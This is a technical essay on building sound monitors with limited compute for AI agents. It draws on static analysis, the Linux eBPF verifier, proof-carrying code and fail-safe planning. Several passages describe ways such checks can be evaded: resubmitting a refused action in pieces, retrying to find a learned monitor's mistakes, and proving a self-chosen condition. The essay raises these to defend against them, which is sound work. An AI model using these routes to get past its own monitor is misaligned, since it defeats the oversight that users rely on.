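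The same caution can permanently block a harmless script. Suppose the script reads its file names from a text file that lists old build products. If the monitor has no information about that file's contents, it can't narrow the possible paths beyond "`build/` followed by any text", however long it runs. The agent could fix this by having the script check that each name has the form `out_N.o` before it deletes anything. The monitor can use that check in the same way as `i < 1000`.

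### When a longer analysis gives a coarser result

The proof covers a monitor that uses extra compute to refine the description it already has. If the monitor uses it to run a different analysis, the result can be worse, and widening is one reason. Suppose a quick analysis has the interval [0, 2] at the top of a loop. Another round gives [0, 2] again, so the analysis is finished. A more careful analysis has [0, 1] at the same point, and its next round gives [0, 2]. Because the upper bound has risen, widening sends it to infinity. Narrowing may bring it back down, but isn't guaranteed to.

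Both results are sound, but the monitor with more compute might refuse a program that the other allows, which breaks the monotone condition. The monitor with more compute can fix this by keeping the quick result and taking the overlap of the two descriptions. Every reachable state is in both descriptions, so it is also in their overlap, which is at least as precise as either.

Mansur, Mariano and colleagues (2020), in *Automatically Tailoring Static Analysis to Custom Usage Scenarios*, show how much the choice of analysis matters. Their tool, Tailor, picks settings for an existing analyser to suit a particular piece of code and a time limit. One file from the video program FFmpeg contained 45 assertions about common bugs, such as division by zero:

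| Settings | Time | Assertions proved |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.35 seconds | 17 of 45 |
| Chosen by Tailor | 0.57 seconds | 22 of 45 |
| Most precise | over 6 minutes | 26 of 45 |

The number of assertions proved rises with the time spent, but the 22 assertions may not include all of the 17. Tailor's settings used a completely different kind of description from the default. On a file from the download tool curl, the default settings proved 2 of 33 assertions in 0.23 seconds and Tailor's proved 8 in 7.6 seconds. The most precise analysis had not finished after 15 minutes, so a monitor that spent a 15-minute budget on it alone would have proved nothing.

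Tailor can also run several analyses in a row. Each one accepts the assertions that earlier ones have proved and works on the rest. Proved assertions accumulate just as permissions from clearing stages do, as long as the monitor always runs its stages in the same order.

### Analyses built for limited budgets

An ordinary analyser that hits a limit during its upward phase has no usable result. Heo, Oh and Yang (2019) point out in *Resource-aware Program Analysis via Online Abstraction Coarsening* that such analysers discard their intermediate results. Researchers have found several ways to get usable results from a limited budget.

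One way to keep an analysis sound when it is cut short is to produce a coarse but sound answer quickly and then improve it. Chu, Jaffar and Murali (2016) do this in *Incremental Quantitative Analysis on Dynamic Costs* for quantities such as the longest time a program can take. In one example, a program has three optional steps that cost 3, 2 and 1 units. The first pass ignores whether the steps can happen in the same run, so its upper bound is 6. The analysis then traces the path that would cost 6 and finds that the 3-unit and 2-unit steps never occur together. This lowers the bound to 4, the combined cost of the 3-unit and 1-unit steps. Tracing that path shows that these two never occur together either, so the bound falls to 3, which is exact.

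For a monitor, the units might be emails. If the user allows a script to send at most four, the monitor refuses the script after the first pass and allows it after the second. The algorithm also keeps a lower bound on the worst case, based on paths it has analysed exactly. If that lower bound exceeded the user's limit, the monitor could return "found unsafe" instead of "unknown". The method works only when every loop has a known maximum number of rounds, because the analysis unrolls each loop into separate steps. It would suit the delete script but not a program meant to run indefinitely.

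Sui and Xue (2017), in *Demand-Driven Pointer Analysis with Strong Updates via Value-Flow Refinement*, describe Supa, a tool that finds what each pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) in a C program may refer to. Before it receives any queries, Supa runs a fast analysis of the whole program that ignores statement order and computes an over-approximation for every pointer. When a query about one pointer arrives, Supa traces values backwards through the program to rule out possibilities. If the query's budget runs out first, Supa tries a less precise method with a separate budget, and if that also runs out, it returns the over-approximation it computed at the start.

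In a worked example, the full trace shows that a pointer can refer only to memory that the program has initialised. With a budget of three steps, Supa instead returns the answer from the preparatory analysis, which also includes uninitialised memory and so causes a false alarm. Sui and Xue prove that Supa is sound as long as the preparatory analysis is. On 18 open-source programs, with a limit of 10,000 steps per query, Supa's simpler version averaged 0.18 seconds per query and reached 97.4% of the precision of a comparable whole-program analysis.

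A monitor for a coding agent could do the same by analysing the project's existing scripts coarsely at the start of a session, then refining the result when the agent wants to run one. If compute ran short at that point, the result would be less precise but still sound. But the coarse result describes the script as it was at the start of the session, so the monitor must discard it if the agent has since edited the script.

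Heo and colleagues instead start with the most precise description and make it coarser as memory runs out. Their analysis first keeps a separate interval for each variable at each line. To save memory, it can switch a variable to a single interval for the whole program. In one example, there are five variables and room for ten intervals. Keeping separate intervals for every variable would take twelve, but switching every variable to a single interval would lose a fact that the analysis has to prove. The analysis switches three of the variables as it runs and proves everything it needs to within the limit.

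Heo and colleagues trained a controller on ten smaller programs to decide how much to merge, then tested it on eight C programs of 129,000 to 503,000 lines. An analysis that fixed its level of detail in advance ran out of memory on three of them, even with 128 GB. The version with the controller finished all eight with either 64 GB or 128 GB. It raised fewer alarms on every program with 128 GB than with 64 GB, although the total fell by only about 5%. Each run took between 4 and 42 hours, so the method in this form is suited to overnight checks of large programs, not to a monitor that an agent is waiting for.

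The controller is still useful to monitor designers as an example, because it is a learned component whose mistakes cannot make the analysis clear an unsafe program. Every merged description remains an over-approximation, so the worst the controller can do is cause extra alarms or let the memory run out, and the monitor would refuse in both cases. A learned model can therefore decide where a sound analysis should use its compute, even if nobody can prove anything about the model.

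An analysis can also return finished parts of its answer. Mikos, a tool by Kim and colleagues, checks each assertion at the earliest safe moment and then frees the memory it no longer needs. It can check an assertion inside two nested loops once the description of the outer loop has stopped growing, without waiting for the rest of the program. If time runs out, the assertions checked so far keep their results. On 784 benchmark programs, Mikos used on average about 4% as much memory as the analyser it extends, with the same results. For one program, memory use fell from 46 GB to 56 MB. These savings also make the analysis less likely to reach its memory limit.

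### What precision costs

Rice's theorem implies that every sound analyser that always finishes must raise some false alarms. *Abstract Interpretation*, an online overview of the field, notes that tools with very few false alarms do exist for specific families of programs and properties. Astrée, an analyser for safety-critical control software, is one such tool.

In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues (2003) wanted to prove that a control program of 132,000 lines of C would never divide by zero, overflow or read outside an array. An earlier version of their analyser raised 1,200 false alarms on it. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that if 5% of the checks in a program of a few hundred thousand lines raised false alarms, engineers would need several years of work to deal with them by hand.

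The team began with a program that had run for ten years without the kind of error the analyser looks for, so they could assume that nearly every alarm was false. They traced a sample of alarms to the points where the analysis had lost information, improved the analyser there and ran it again. A single improvement often removed dozens or hundreds of alarms.

Some improvements were new kinds of description, including one that can express a relation between two variables, such as "x and y never differ by more than 10", which intervals cannot. The team also changed the widening operator to jump to the next number on a list of thresholds instead of going straight to infinity. In the end, 11 alarms were left, and only 3 on some versions of the program.

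This precision took compute as well as expert time. The full analysis took an hour and 40 minutes on the largest program. To limit the computation, Astrée tracks relations only within small groups of variables. In one program, only 400 of the 2,600 groups it created improved the result. The team therefore ran the full analysis at night, recorded which groups had helped and used only those the next day. On the largest program, this cut the time to 40 minutes and the memory from 550 MB to 150 MB. The shortcut is safe even if the program has changed in the meantime, because leaving out a group makes the description coarser but never removes a real behaviour.

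Developers of an agent's monitor could hardly copy the rest of the process. The programs Astrée analysed were very similar. A tool had generated most of their code, they never requested memory while running, and they used pointers in only one limited way. An agent may write a Python script in one step and a shell command in the next, and nobody will spend months adapting an analyser to them. Giving common actions a fixed form, as suggested earlier, would bring developers closer to Astrée's situation, because the analysis would have to be precise only for those forms.

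### What soundness leaves out

A sound analysis can be relied on only if its assumptions about the program's environment are true. Users of Astrée have to supply the range of values that the hardware inputs can take, and the result holds only while the inputs stay within that range. The analysis of the delete script similarly assumes that `build` is an ordinary folder. If `build` is a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another folder, the script deletes files in that other folder even though every path still begins with `build/`. The monitor has to check for this and prevent anyone from replacing the folder between the check and the deletion.

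Practical analysers also make deliberate exceptions. Supa does not model arithmetic that moves a pointer outside the data structure it refers to, because the C standard leaves its effect undefined. Real programs can still do this, by accident or because an attacker wants them to. When Astrée finds a possible overflow, it raises an alarm and continues with only the values that did not overflow, so the rest of its results hold only if the overflow never happens. This does not affect a monitor that refuses after any alarm, but if an operator wrongly dismisses the alarm as false, the analysis guarantees nothing about what happens after the overflow.

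Agents' scripts probably raise these problems more often than control software does. A script may call a program that the analyser has no model of, or build a command as text and then run it. A sound analyser must assume that such a step could do anything, so the monitor refuses. An analyser that ignores the step will clear more scripts but is no longer sound.

The hardest limit is that somebody has to define what counts as harm. Blanchet and colleagues remark that even "failure" is difficult to define without a formal specification. They chose errors such as division by zero because every critical program should avoid them and an analyser can find the relevant conditions in the code itself. Few of the harms that worry an agent's user meet both criteria. An analysis can check that an agent deletes files only inside `build`, but not that it deletes nothing the user still needs, and the build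 folder may well contain the only copy of yesterday's test results. Likewise, an analysis can show that a script sends data to only one server, but it cannot determine whether a particular message is confidential.

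## The Linux kernel's program verifier, which rejects what it cannot finish checking

Since 2014, the Linux kernel has included a static analyser with a limited compute budget. It checks small programs that users want to run inside the kernel and rejects any it cannot finish checking. More than a decade of use has shown the drawbacks of this policy and how it can fail.

### Programs that run inside the kernel

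The kernel is the core of an operating system and has full access to the machine's memory and hardware. eBPF lets users add programs to the kernel without changing its own code or restarting the machine. A user attaches a program to an event, such as the arrival of a network packet, and the kernel runs the program each time the event occurs (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024, *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*). Companies use eBPF to route traffic, measure performance and enforce security rules.

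A bug in an eBPF program could crash or hang the whole machine, or leak data from the kernel's memory. According to eBPF Docs' *Verifier*, the kernel guards against this by checking the program once, before loading it, and then runs it at full speed. Supervising every step as the program runs would be slow. The verifier, the part of the kernel that does the checking, has to show that the program will stop, read only memory it is allowed to read, and release any lock it takes.

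### How the verifier works through a program

An eBPF program calculates in 11 registers, each holding a 64-bit number. The verifier starts at the first instruction and keeps an over-approximation of what each register may hold. Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, explain that this over-approximation has five parts: four intervals, each for a different way of reading the number, and a pattern of known and unknown bits. The pattern 01x0, for example, means 4 or 6. If the interval is [2, 6], the verifier can use the pattern to tighten it to [4, 6].

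At a branch, the verifier splits its description in two, as interval analysis does, then follows one path and saves the other for later. It checks every memory access on each path and rejects the program if any value in the description would make the access invalid.

Twenty branches in a row can create 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths, so the verifier uses state pruning to avoid following them all. When a path reaches an instruction that an earlier path has passed through, the verifier compares the two descriptions. If the earlier description covers everything in the new one, the verifier drops the new path because the rest of it has already been checked.

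The verifier follows an ordinary loop one round at a time, so a loop that runs 100 times with 20 instructions and a few branches in its body adds a few thousand instructions to the count. The verifier rejects a program once it has processed one million instructions, including repeats. *BPF verifier complexity limit* (viveksb007, 2026) shows that this count depends little on the program's length. One version of a small demonstration program had 38 instructions and exceeded the limit. Another version, with the same logic but one function kept separate, had 43 instructions and passed after the verifier had processed 6,742.

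When the verifier reaches its instruction limit, rejecting the program is the only sound verdict, because any path it hasn't followed could contain a violation. Lowering the limit can only add rejections. The verifier proceeds the same way whatever the limit is, so if it clears a program within 100,000 instructions, it also clears it under a limit of a million. Because the limit counts instructions instead of seconds, a busy machine takes longer but reaches the same verdict. Under a time limit, the verdict could depend on how busy the machine is.

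### Where the limit came from

Before Linux 5.2, released in 2019, a program could have at most 4,096 instructions, and the verifier would process at most 131,072 (usually given as 128,000). Starovoitov (2019) raised both limits to one million in the patch *bpf*, citing the verifier's speed. By then, improvements to the verifier let it process a million instructions in about a tenth of a second on a typical machine, whereas specially written programs could previously keep it busy for several seconds. The limit of 4,096 still applies to users without administrator rights, according to *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023).

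The verifier's old limits confused users. Adding instructions to a rejected program sometimes got it accepted. Some users wrote tools that capped the amount of work in their program, at 100 for example, and lowered the cap until the verifier accepted the program. Retrying like this is harmless when the check is sound, because anything that passes is safe. With a learned monitor, retrying would amount to searching for its mistakes.

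By 2025, programs often hit the new limit too, and users were asking for a higher one. At a meeting of kernel developers that year, Starovoitov said that one million was just a number that had felt big in 2019. But he argued that well-written programs should rarely reach it, and advised users to change their programs. For example, they could put repeated work in separate functions that the verifier checks only once, or use a newer kind of loop that the kernel stops if it runs too long.

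The newer loops need less checking because the verifier does not have to prove that they end. If a round finishes with the same description it started with, the verifier has found a fixpoint and can stop. But if the counter starts at exactly 0, its description changes every round, and the verifier may go through them all. The programmer can avoid this by starting the counter from a variable that the verifier treats as unknown, because an unknown number plus one is still unknown. Giving the verifier less information in this way reduces the compute it needs. Starovoitov admitted that such rules were not obvious even to him.

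Developers are also trying to improve how the verifier handles ordinary loops. In *Loops handling by BPF verifier and what should we do about it?*, Zingerman (2025) named overly crude widening as one of the current problems. According to *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution*, his work on a better method was still in progress in 2026.

### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied what developers do when the verifier rejects a safe program. They searched the change logs of eBPF projects, including Cilium, Aya and Katran, and read the matching entries by hand. They found 72 changes that developers had made to get a program past the verifier, and confirmed that the original program was safe in every case.

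| What the developers did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Split or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits | 27 |
| Steered the compiler towards code the verifier accepts | 22 |
| Rewrote code so that the verifier could follow it | 15 |
| Worked around bugs in the verifier | 9 |
| Wrote their own version of a standard function | 1 |

The cases add up to 74, probably because they include two problems from other projects that the study also discusses.

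One of those projects, BMC, speeds up a widely used data cache by answering some requests inside the kernel. Its design needs two eBPF programs, but the developers had to split them into seven to stay within the verifier's limits at the time. This made the code harder to maintain and slowed it down when data had to pass from one program to the next. Even then, the loops that read packets created too many branches, so the developers also had to restrict the size of the data BMC could handle.

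In Cilium, which manages networking between servers, the compiler once copied a memory address in a way that made the verifier treat it as an ordinary number. The verifier then rejected the program for using a number as an address. The developers replaced that line with hand-written assembly so that the compiler would not change it.

Splitting a program works because the verifier checks each part separately, with a new budget. Checking the parts separately is sound for memory access, since a chain of programs accesses only permitted memory if every program in it does. It is less reliable for properties of the whole chain. Jia and colleagues cite reports that chained programs can overflow the kernel's stack, a small area of working memory, even though the verifier is supposed to prevent this.

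The same workaround would be more dangerous with an AI monitor. Reading a confidential file may be harmless, and so may uploading a file, but doing one after the other can leak data. If a monitor refuses an action because it is too long to check, and the agent resubmits it in pieces, the monitor has to consider the pieces together.

The Rex study looked only for workarounds, so it does not show what share of rejections are mistaken. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 235 rejections from sources such as Stack Overflow and GitHub. It classified 191 as bugs in the program and 44, or 19%, as rejections of correct code. But it counted a rejection as a program bug if the developer fixed it by changing the source code. Many of the workarounds in the Rex study would meet that test, so the share of mistaken rejections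 may be higher than 19%.

### When the verifier itself is wrong

The shortcuts that keep the verifier under its million-instruction limit can cause it to accept an unsafe program, though the limit itself cannot. State pruning is the clearest example. Suppose one path reaches an instruction with 5 in a register, and the verifier finds that everything after that point is safe. A second path then arrives with 9 in the same register. If the rest of the program never uses the register, the verifier can drop the second path. But if a later instruction uses the number as a position in an 8-byte buffer, 5 is inside the buffer and 9 is not, so the verifier has to follow the second path too.

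The verifier tracks which values its earlier conclusions relied on. If it misses one, it may drop a path it needed to check. Chaignon (2026), in *state pruning timeline*, lists several corrections to this tracking, including fixes in Linux 5.3 and 6.2. Linux 6.7 introduced stricter comparisons for some loops and fixed a case in which the verifier had not checked every iteration. Tardy and Chaignon (2025), in *Making Sense of State Pruning*, estimate that pruning and its supporting algorithms make up about 15% of the verifier. They warn that bugs in this code can make the verifier treat working code as unreachable and remove it.

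Other errors only cause extra rejections. Vishwanathan and colleagues studied one that had persisted for more than three years. Suppose a register's interval is [0, 15], but its bit pattern shows that it must be exactly 15. If the program tests whether the value is at most 10, the "yes" branch can never run. An older version of the verifier checked only the interval, so it followed that branch with an interval of [0, 10], which contradicts the bit pattern. When it detected the contradiction, it reset the register to "any value" and continued.

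This reset is sound, but it can lead the verifier to reject a program because of behavior on an impossible path, or to use up its budget checking that path. In one incident, the verifier rejected Cilium's valid networking programs when a machine restarted, and an entire cluster of servers lost connectivity. Earlier proofs that the verifier's operations were sound did not reveal the problem because they applied only to descriptions containing at least one possible value. Vishwanathan and colleagues add a quick test for contradictions, which lets the verifier drop impossible branches at an average overhead of 1.48%. Linux has adopted the test's central operation.

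Another approach is to limit the damage when the verifier is wrong. *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* (Sun and Su, 2025) presents a prototype that enforces the verifier's descriptions while the program runs. This adds back some of the run-time checking that the verifier was meant to make unnecessary, but the prototype slowed programs by only 1.2% on average.

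Jia and colleagues note that eBPF's developers now aim to prevent accidents by trusted administrators rather than attacks. New vulnerabilities in the verifier keep appearing, and checking a program's text cannot fully prevent attacks that exploit the processor's behaviour. Linux and its major distributions have therefore moved away from letting ordinary users load eBPF programs. A monitor for AI agents may face code written to get past it, so a verifier of this kind may not be enough by itself.

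### Making the submitter supply the proof

In 1997, George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which whoever submits a program also supplies a proof that it is safe. The system that receives the program only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one. It does not have to trust the submitter, because a false proof fails the check.

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that needs such a proof. The program writes s bytes to an 800-byte buffer, where s is between 0 and 800, and then writes at most 800 − s bytes immediately after them. The second write can never go past byte 800. However, the verifier keeps separate intervals for that write's starting point and length, both [0, 800], so it calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

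Sun (2025), in *bpf*, a proposed set of changes to the kernel, would let the submitter resolve cases like this one. The verifier pauses and states what would have to be true for the program to be unsafe:

0 ≤ s ≤ 800 and s + (800 − s) > 800.

It sends this condition to a solver outside the kernel. The solver proves that no value of s satisfies it, since the left side of the second inequality is always 800. The kernel checks the proof, which in this example has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long, and then resumes its analysis. If no valid proof arrives, the rejection stands, so the proof checker is a clearing stage.

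With this method, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. The proof checker has about 5,000 lines of code, compared with more than 500,000 in the solver. But checking the largest proofs, at around 8 MB, took up to 3 seconds, about 30 times as long as the verifier needs to process a million instructions. A monitor would therefore have to limit the size of the proofs it accepts. A related system, Proof-Carrying BPF, produces the proofs when the program is compiled, so the kernel never has to wait for the solver.

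Even a small checker can have serious bugs. Cai and colleagues found 13 in the checker from Sun's project. It accepted some proof steps without checking them, and they showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program accepted. Their replacement, Keel, is 1.3 times as fast and comes with a computer-checked proof that it accepts only valid conclusions and that its time and memory use grow at most linearly with input size. But Keel still relies on the verifier to produce the right condition, since a correct proof of the wrong one would not guarantee that the program is safe.

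Sun also suggests, as future work, that submitters could supply descriptions of loops, which would use the closed descriptions from the previous section. For the counter that stops at 1000, plain iteration needs about a thousand rounds to find the interval [0, 1000]. If the submitter supplies that interval, the kernel needs only one round to confirm it, because F([0, 1000]) = [0, 1000]. If the submitter falsely claims [0, 9], the kernel rejects the claim after one round, because F([0, 9]) = [0, 10], which does not fit inside [0, 9].

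### What an AI agent could supply

An agent could do the same for a monitor. For the script that deletes build files, it could state that `i` is always between 0 and 999 at the delete command and that `name` always has the form `out_N.o`. The monitor would confirm that each instruction preserves these facts and that the facts keep every path inside `build`. The agent would use its own compute to find the facts, so the monitor could clear the script on a smaller budget. If the agent were mistaken or dishonest, the check would fail and the monitor would refuse.

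Language models can already help with this kind of work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, by He, Li and colleagues, describes a framework that uses them to automate the search for proofs about system software. An agent could also rewrite a refused script into a form that is easier to check, but it needs to know why the monitor refused. Zheng and colleagues asked three language models to repair 75 rejected eBPF programs. The models fixed between 0 and 28 of them at the first attempt when given the verifier's own log, and between 8 and 38 when given a report that showed where the program had lost the fact the verifier needed. The most capable current models would probably do better on both tests.

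The agent must not choose what the proof has to show. In Sun's design, the kernel generates the condition, and the submitter only proves it. If an agent could write its own condition, it might correctly prove that a script never divides by zero when the user cared about which files it deletes. As with a stored analysis, any later edit to the script must invalidate the proof.

An agent also cannot prove facts that the script does not contain. Whether `build` is a link to another folder depends on the file system, and whether the user agreed to the deletion depends on what the user wrote. The agent's claims about either are not proof, however well it argues for them, so the monitor has to look at the folder and read the user's message itself.

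## Planning algorithms that stay safe when interrupted

The kernel verifier can reject a program without risk because the program has not started running. A moving robot, or an agent halfway through a task, cannot safely do nothing when its planner runs out of time. Researchers have studied planning under time limits since the 1980s. One solution is to have a safe stopping plan ready before each step begins.

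### Algorithms that return an answer at any moment

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot beside a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and someone behind it puts down objects at irregular intervals. The robot must classify each object before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an object's image, the more likely it is to be right, but the time it has for each object depends on the speed of the belt and the number of objects.

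If a robot has only one second, a procedure that always takes two gives it no answer. Dean and Boddy therefore proposed anytime algorithms, which can be stopped at any moment and return better results the longer they run. Pausing and resuming them should also take almost no time, so that the robot can switch between objects.

A performance profile shows how answer quality depends on running time. For the two-second procedure, quality stays at zero and then jumps to its final value. If time runs out before the jump, the robot falls back on a default reaction, such as doing nothing. Other profiles rise quickly at first and then level off. A robot with several such tasks does best to give each slice of time to the task that will gain the most from it, among those whose deadlines have not passed. A monitor with several actions waiting could divide its compute in the same way.

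In *Composing Real-Time Systems*, Russell and Zilberstein (1991) distinguished interruptible algorithms from contract algorithms, which need to know their time limit in advance. A contract algorithm can choose a method that just fits the limit, but it may have no useful result if something stops it early.

Repeated runs can turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The system runs it with a limit of one second, then two, four and eight, and keeps the latest result. If an interruption comes just before the eight-second run ends, almost 15 seconds have passed and the system has only the result of the four-second run. In the worst case, this method takes about four times as long as a contract algorithm given the limit from the start. As with repeated static analyses, a monitor that works this way should keep every permission that a sound run has granted.

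### Why a better plan may not be a safer one

*Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) describes anytime algorithms as a way to trade deliberation time for quality. But an algorithm with good average quality can still be unsafe if it is interrupted early. Suppose a robot sorts objects on a conveyor belt, and some are batteries, which catch fire if the robot sends them to a crusher. The robot recognises 80% of the batteries after a quarter of a second and 99% after two seconds. This is a good performance profile, but if the robot acts after a quarter of a second, one battery in five goes to the crusher. A slower procedure that gave no early answer would be safer, provided the robot left an object on the belt when it had no answer.

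Extra planning time can even make a plan more dangerous. If a delivery robot's planner minimises travel time, it might first find a route around a building site, then replace it with a faster route across the site.

Designers can keep a planner safe when it is interrupted by separating the ranking of movements from the safety check. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a learned model to rank possible movements by expected progress and risk, while a fixed check of the robot's geometry, joint limits and braking distance decides which movements are permitted. The learned model can reorder the permitted movements but cannot add to them. If the ranking stops early, the robot may therefore choose a poor movement, but it will still be a permitted one. In simulation, the full system succeeded 7 percentage points more often than one with only the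 fixed check.

### A verified fallback before every step

A robot needs a fallback action in case no movement passes the check by the deadline. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), each plan for a self-driving car has two parts. The first covers the car's intended movement until the next planning step, and the second brings the car to a safe state. The planner checks both parts against an over-approximation of the places that other road users could reach. If the plan fails the check, the planner moves the intended acceleration closer to the fail-safe manoeuvre and tries again. If no version passes, the car carries out the fail-safe part of its previous plan, which the planner has already verified.

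*Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design* (2020) applies the idea to robot arms. The arm computes its next plan while it carries out the current one, so the new plan has to start from the position and speed the arm will have when planning time runs out. If the planner finds no safe plan by then, the arm performs the fail-safe manoeuvre from the current plan. In the driving system of *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every component that proposes a behaviour must supply both a planned trajectory and a fail-safe one. Developers of AI agents could similarly require every tool that changes something to come with a way to undo the change or finish it safely.

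*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) extends fail-safe planning to traffic the car cannot see. It cites several real collisions, including one in February 2024 in which a Waymo vehicle struck a cyclist who had been hidden behind a delivery truck.

The planner builds possible trajectories from short movements and keeps a movement only if it meets two conditions. The "hope" condition requires the movement to avoid visible traffic, assuming that traffic behaves as predicted. The "prepare" condition requires a fallback at the end of the movement, in this case braking to a standstill, that avoids every place any visible or hidden road user could reach. The first movement, which the car is about to make, must also avoid all those places.

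We can show by induction that the car always has a safe option:

1. *Start.* The car begins with a fallback that is safe.
2. *Each step.* Suppose the car holds a verified fallback. If the planner finds a movement that passes the checks, the car makes it and arrives with a new verified fallback. If the planner finds none in time, the car carries out the fallback it already holds.

The argument holds however long the planner runs and however good its plans are. If the planner has no compute, the car brakes. More compute lets the planner verify more movements from the same position, so the set of allowed movements grows as long as the planner keeps those it has already verified. The car may still choose a movement the planner found early.

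The proof holds only if the car starts in a safe state and the reachable sets are exact or over-approximated. The second condition is demanding. Nyberg and colleagues assume that the car perceives everything in its line of sight perfectly, and they include only movements that obey traffic rules. The proof therefore does not cover a cyclist whom the sensors miss or a driver who runs a red light. It also assumes that the brakes work and that the car is safe once it has stopped.

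An agent's fallback depends on similar assumptions. Before an agent edits a server's settings file, a monitor might verify that a command can restore the old version. That fallback is unsafe if another administrator can edit the file in the meantime, because restoring the old version would erase their changes. The monitor has to either include other people's possible edits in the reachable states it checks or lock the file.

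### Planning with the fallback in mind

Nyberg and colleagues tested their planner in a simulation of a single lane that passes over a crest. The car wants to travel at 15 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared and replans every 0.2 seconds. At full speed it needs about 25.5 metres to stop, including 3 metres before the brakes take effect. Near the crest it can see only 15 metres ahead, so it must slow to about 11 metres per second to be able to stop for a stationary car just out of sight. They compared three versions of the planner:

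| Planner | Clear road | Stationary car beyond the crest |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only visible traffic | stays near its target speed | cannot stop in time |
| Adds a separate safety filter | brakes hard, then speeds up sharply | stops just in time |
| Includes the fallback in its planning | slows down early | stops in time |

The second and third versions both avoid the collision, but the second keeps choosing speeds that its filter will soon reject, so it brakes hard even when the road is clear. *Decision-theoretic MPC* (2023) draws the same distinction between calculating an emergency manoeuvre after choosing a trajectory and changing the trajectory so that an emergency manoeuvre remains possible.

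An agent that knows its monitor's requirements could likewise plan for them. If the monitor will require a way to restore a file, the agent can back up the file before proposing an edit. If it doesn't, the monitor will refuse the edit and the agent will have to start again.

### Upper and lower bounds on risk

Some useful actions carry a risk that no fallback can remove. A monitor may then allow an action only if its probability of harm is below a limit. This probability takes time to compute, so the monitor's design depends on what can be concluded from an unfinished calculation.

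Suppose each attempt at an action causes harm with probability 0.1, succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise leads to another attempt. If p is the total probability of harm,

p = 0.1 + 0.4p,

so p = 1/6, or about 0.167. Real models can have far too many states to solve by hand. A common method, value iteration, starts with a guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side, here f(x) = 0.1 + 0.4x. The guess can start at 0 or at 1:

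| Round | Starting from 0 | Starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.156 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.162 | 0.188 |
| 5 | 0.165 | 0.175 |

If the limit is 0.15, the monitor should refuse the action. But the estimate that starts from 0 stays below the limit until the third round, so a monitor that uses it would allow the action if time ran out before then. The estimate that starts from 1 never falls below 1/6, so a monitor that uses it refuses at every budget.

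If the limit is 0.2, the action is acceptable, but the upper bound doesn't drop below the limit until the fourth round. The monitor therefore fails conservatively, refusing the action if its budget covers fewer than four rounds and allowing it otherwise.

The lower estimate counts only harm that occurs within a certain number of attempts, while the upper estimate treats every unresolved case as harmful. Each round replaces the upper estimate x with f(x). If x is at least the true probability of harm, p, then f(x) is at least f(p), which equals p, so the upper estimate is safe for the same reason as a closed description in static analysis. It starts at 1 and, because f(1) is less than 1, falls with every round.

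A monitor can use both bounds to return "shown safe" when the upper bound is within the limit, "found unsafe" when the lower bound exceeds it, and "unknown" otherwise. With a limit of 0.15, the verdict is "unknown" until the third round, when it becomes "found unsafe". If the agent can choose between actions, the monitor should assume the most dangerous choice in each state.

Interval iteration bounds the true value from above and below. Ordinary value iteration usually stops when two successive results are close together, which can happen far from the true answer. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives a small example with a true probability of 0.75. Two widely used tools, PRISM and Storm, returned 0.7248, even though their stopping threshold was one in a million. If this had been a probability of harm and the limit had been 0.73, a monitor would have allowed the action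 even though nothing had interrupted the calculation. Interval iteration gave a correct answer but took roughly 300,000 rounds.

### Getting a useful upper bound sooner

An upper bound can also get stuck. Suppose the agent in the example can wait, which leaves everything unchanged, as well as act. The calculation from above becomes

x → max(x, 0.1 + 0.4x).

If the computation starts from 1, the result stays at 1 because waiting preserves the initial guess. The monitor would always refuse, although the true risk is still 1/6. Interval iteration avoids this by first merging each group of states that the agent can move among forever, and keeping only the actions that can lead out of the group. In the example, this removes the option to wait.

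Quatmann and Katoen's sound value iteration needs no starting guess for the upper bound. It separates harm in the first k steps from harm that comes later, and uses the first k steps to bound the rest. In the original example, without waiting, the calculation after one step is

0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.4) = 1/6.

The answer is exact because the model has only one undecided state. With several undecided states, the method calculates the fraction for each and uses the largest for the upper bound and the smallest for the lower bound. In the reported benchmarks, the method was about 20% faster on average.

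Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, instead use the result of ordinary value iteration to guess an upper bound, then prove that the guess is correct. A monitor with a limit of 0.2 could try the limit itself as its guess. Since f(0.2) = 0.18, which is no more than 0.2, the true risk cannot exceed 0.2. This takes one round, compared with four when starting from 1. The same check rejects a guess of 0.15, because f(0.15) = 0.16, which is higher. The check also works when the agent can wait, because max(0.2, 0.18) is still 0.2. The guess could come from a learned model or the agent itself, just as a submitter might supply loop descriptions to the kernel.

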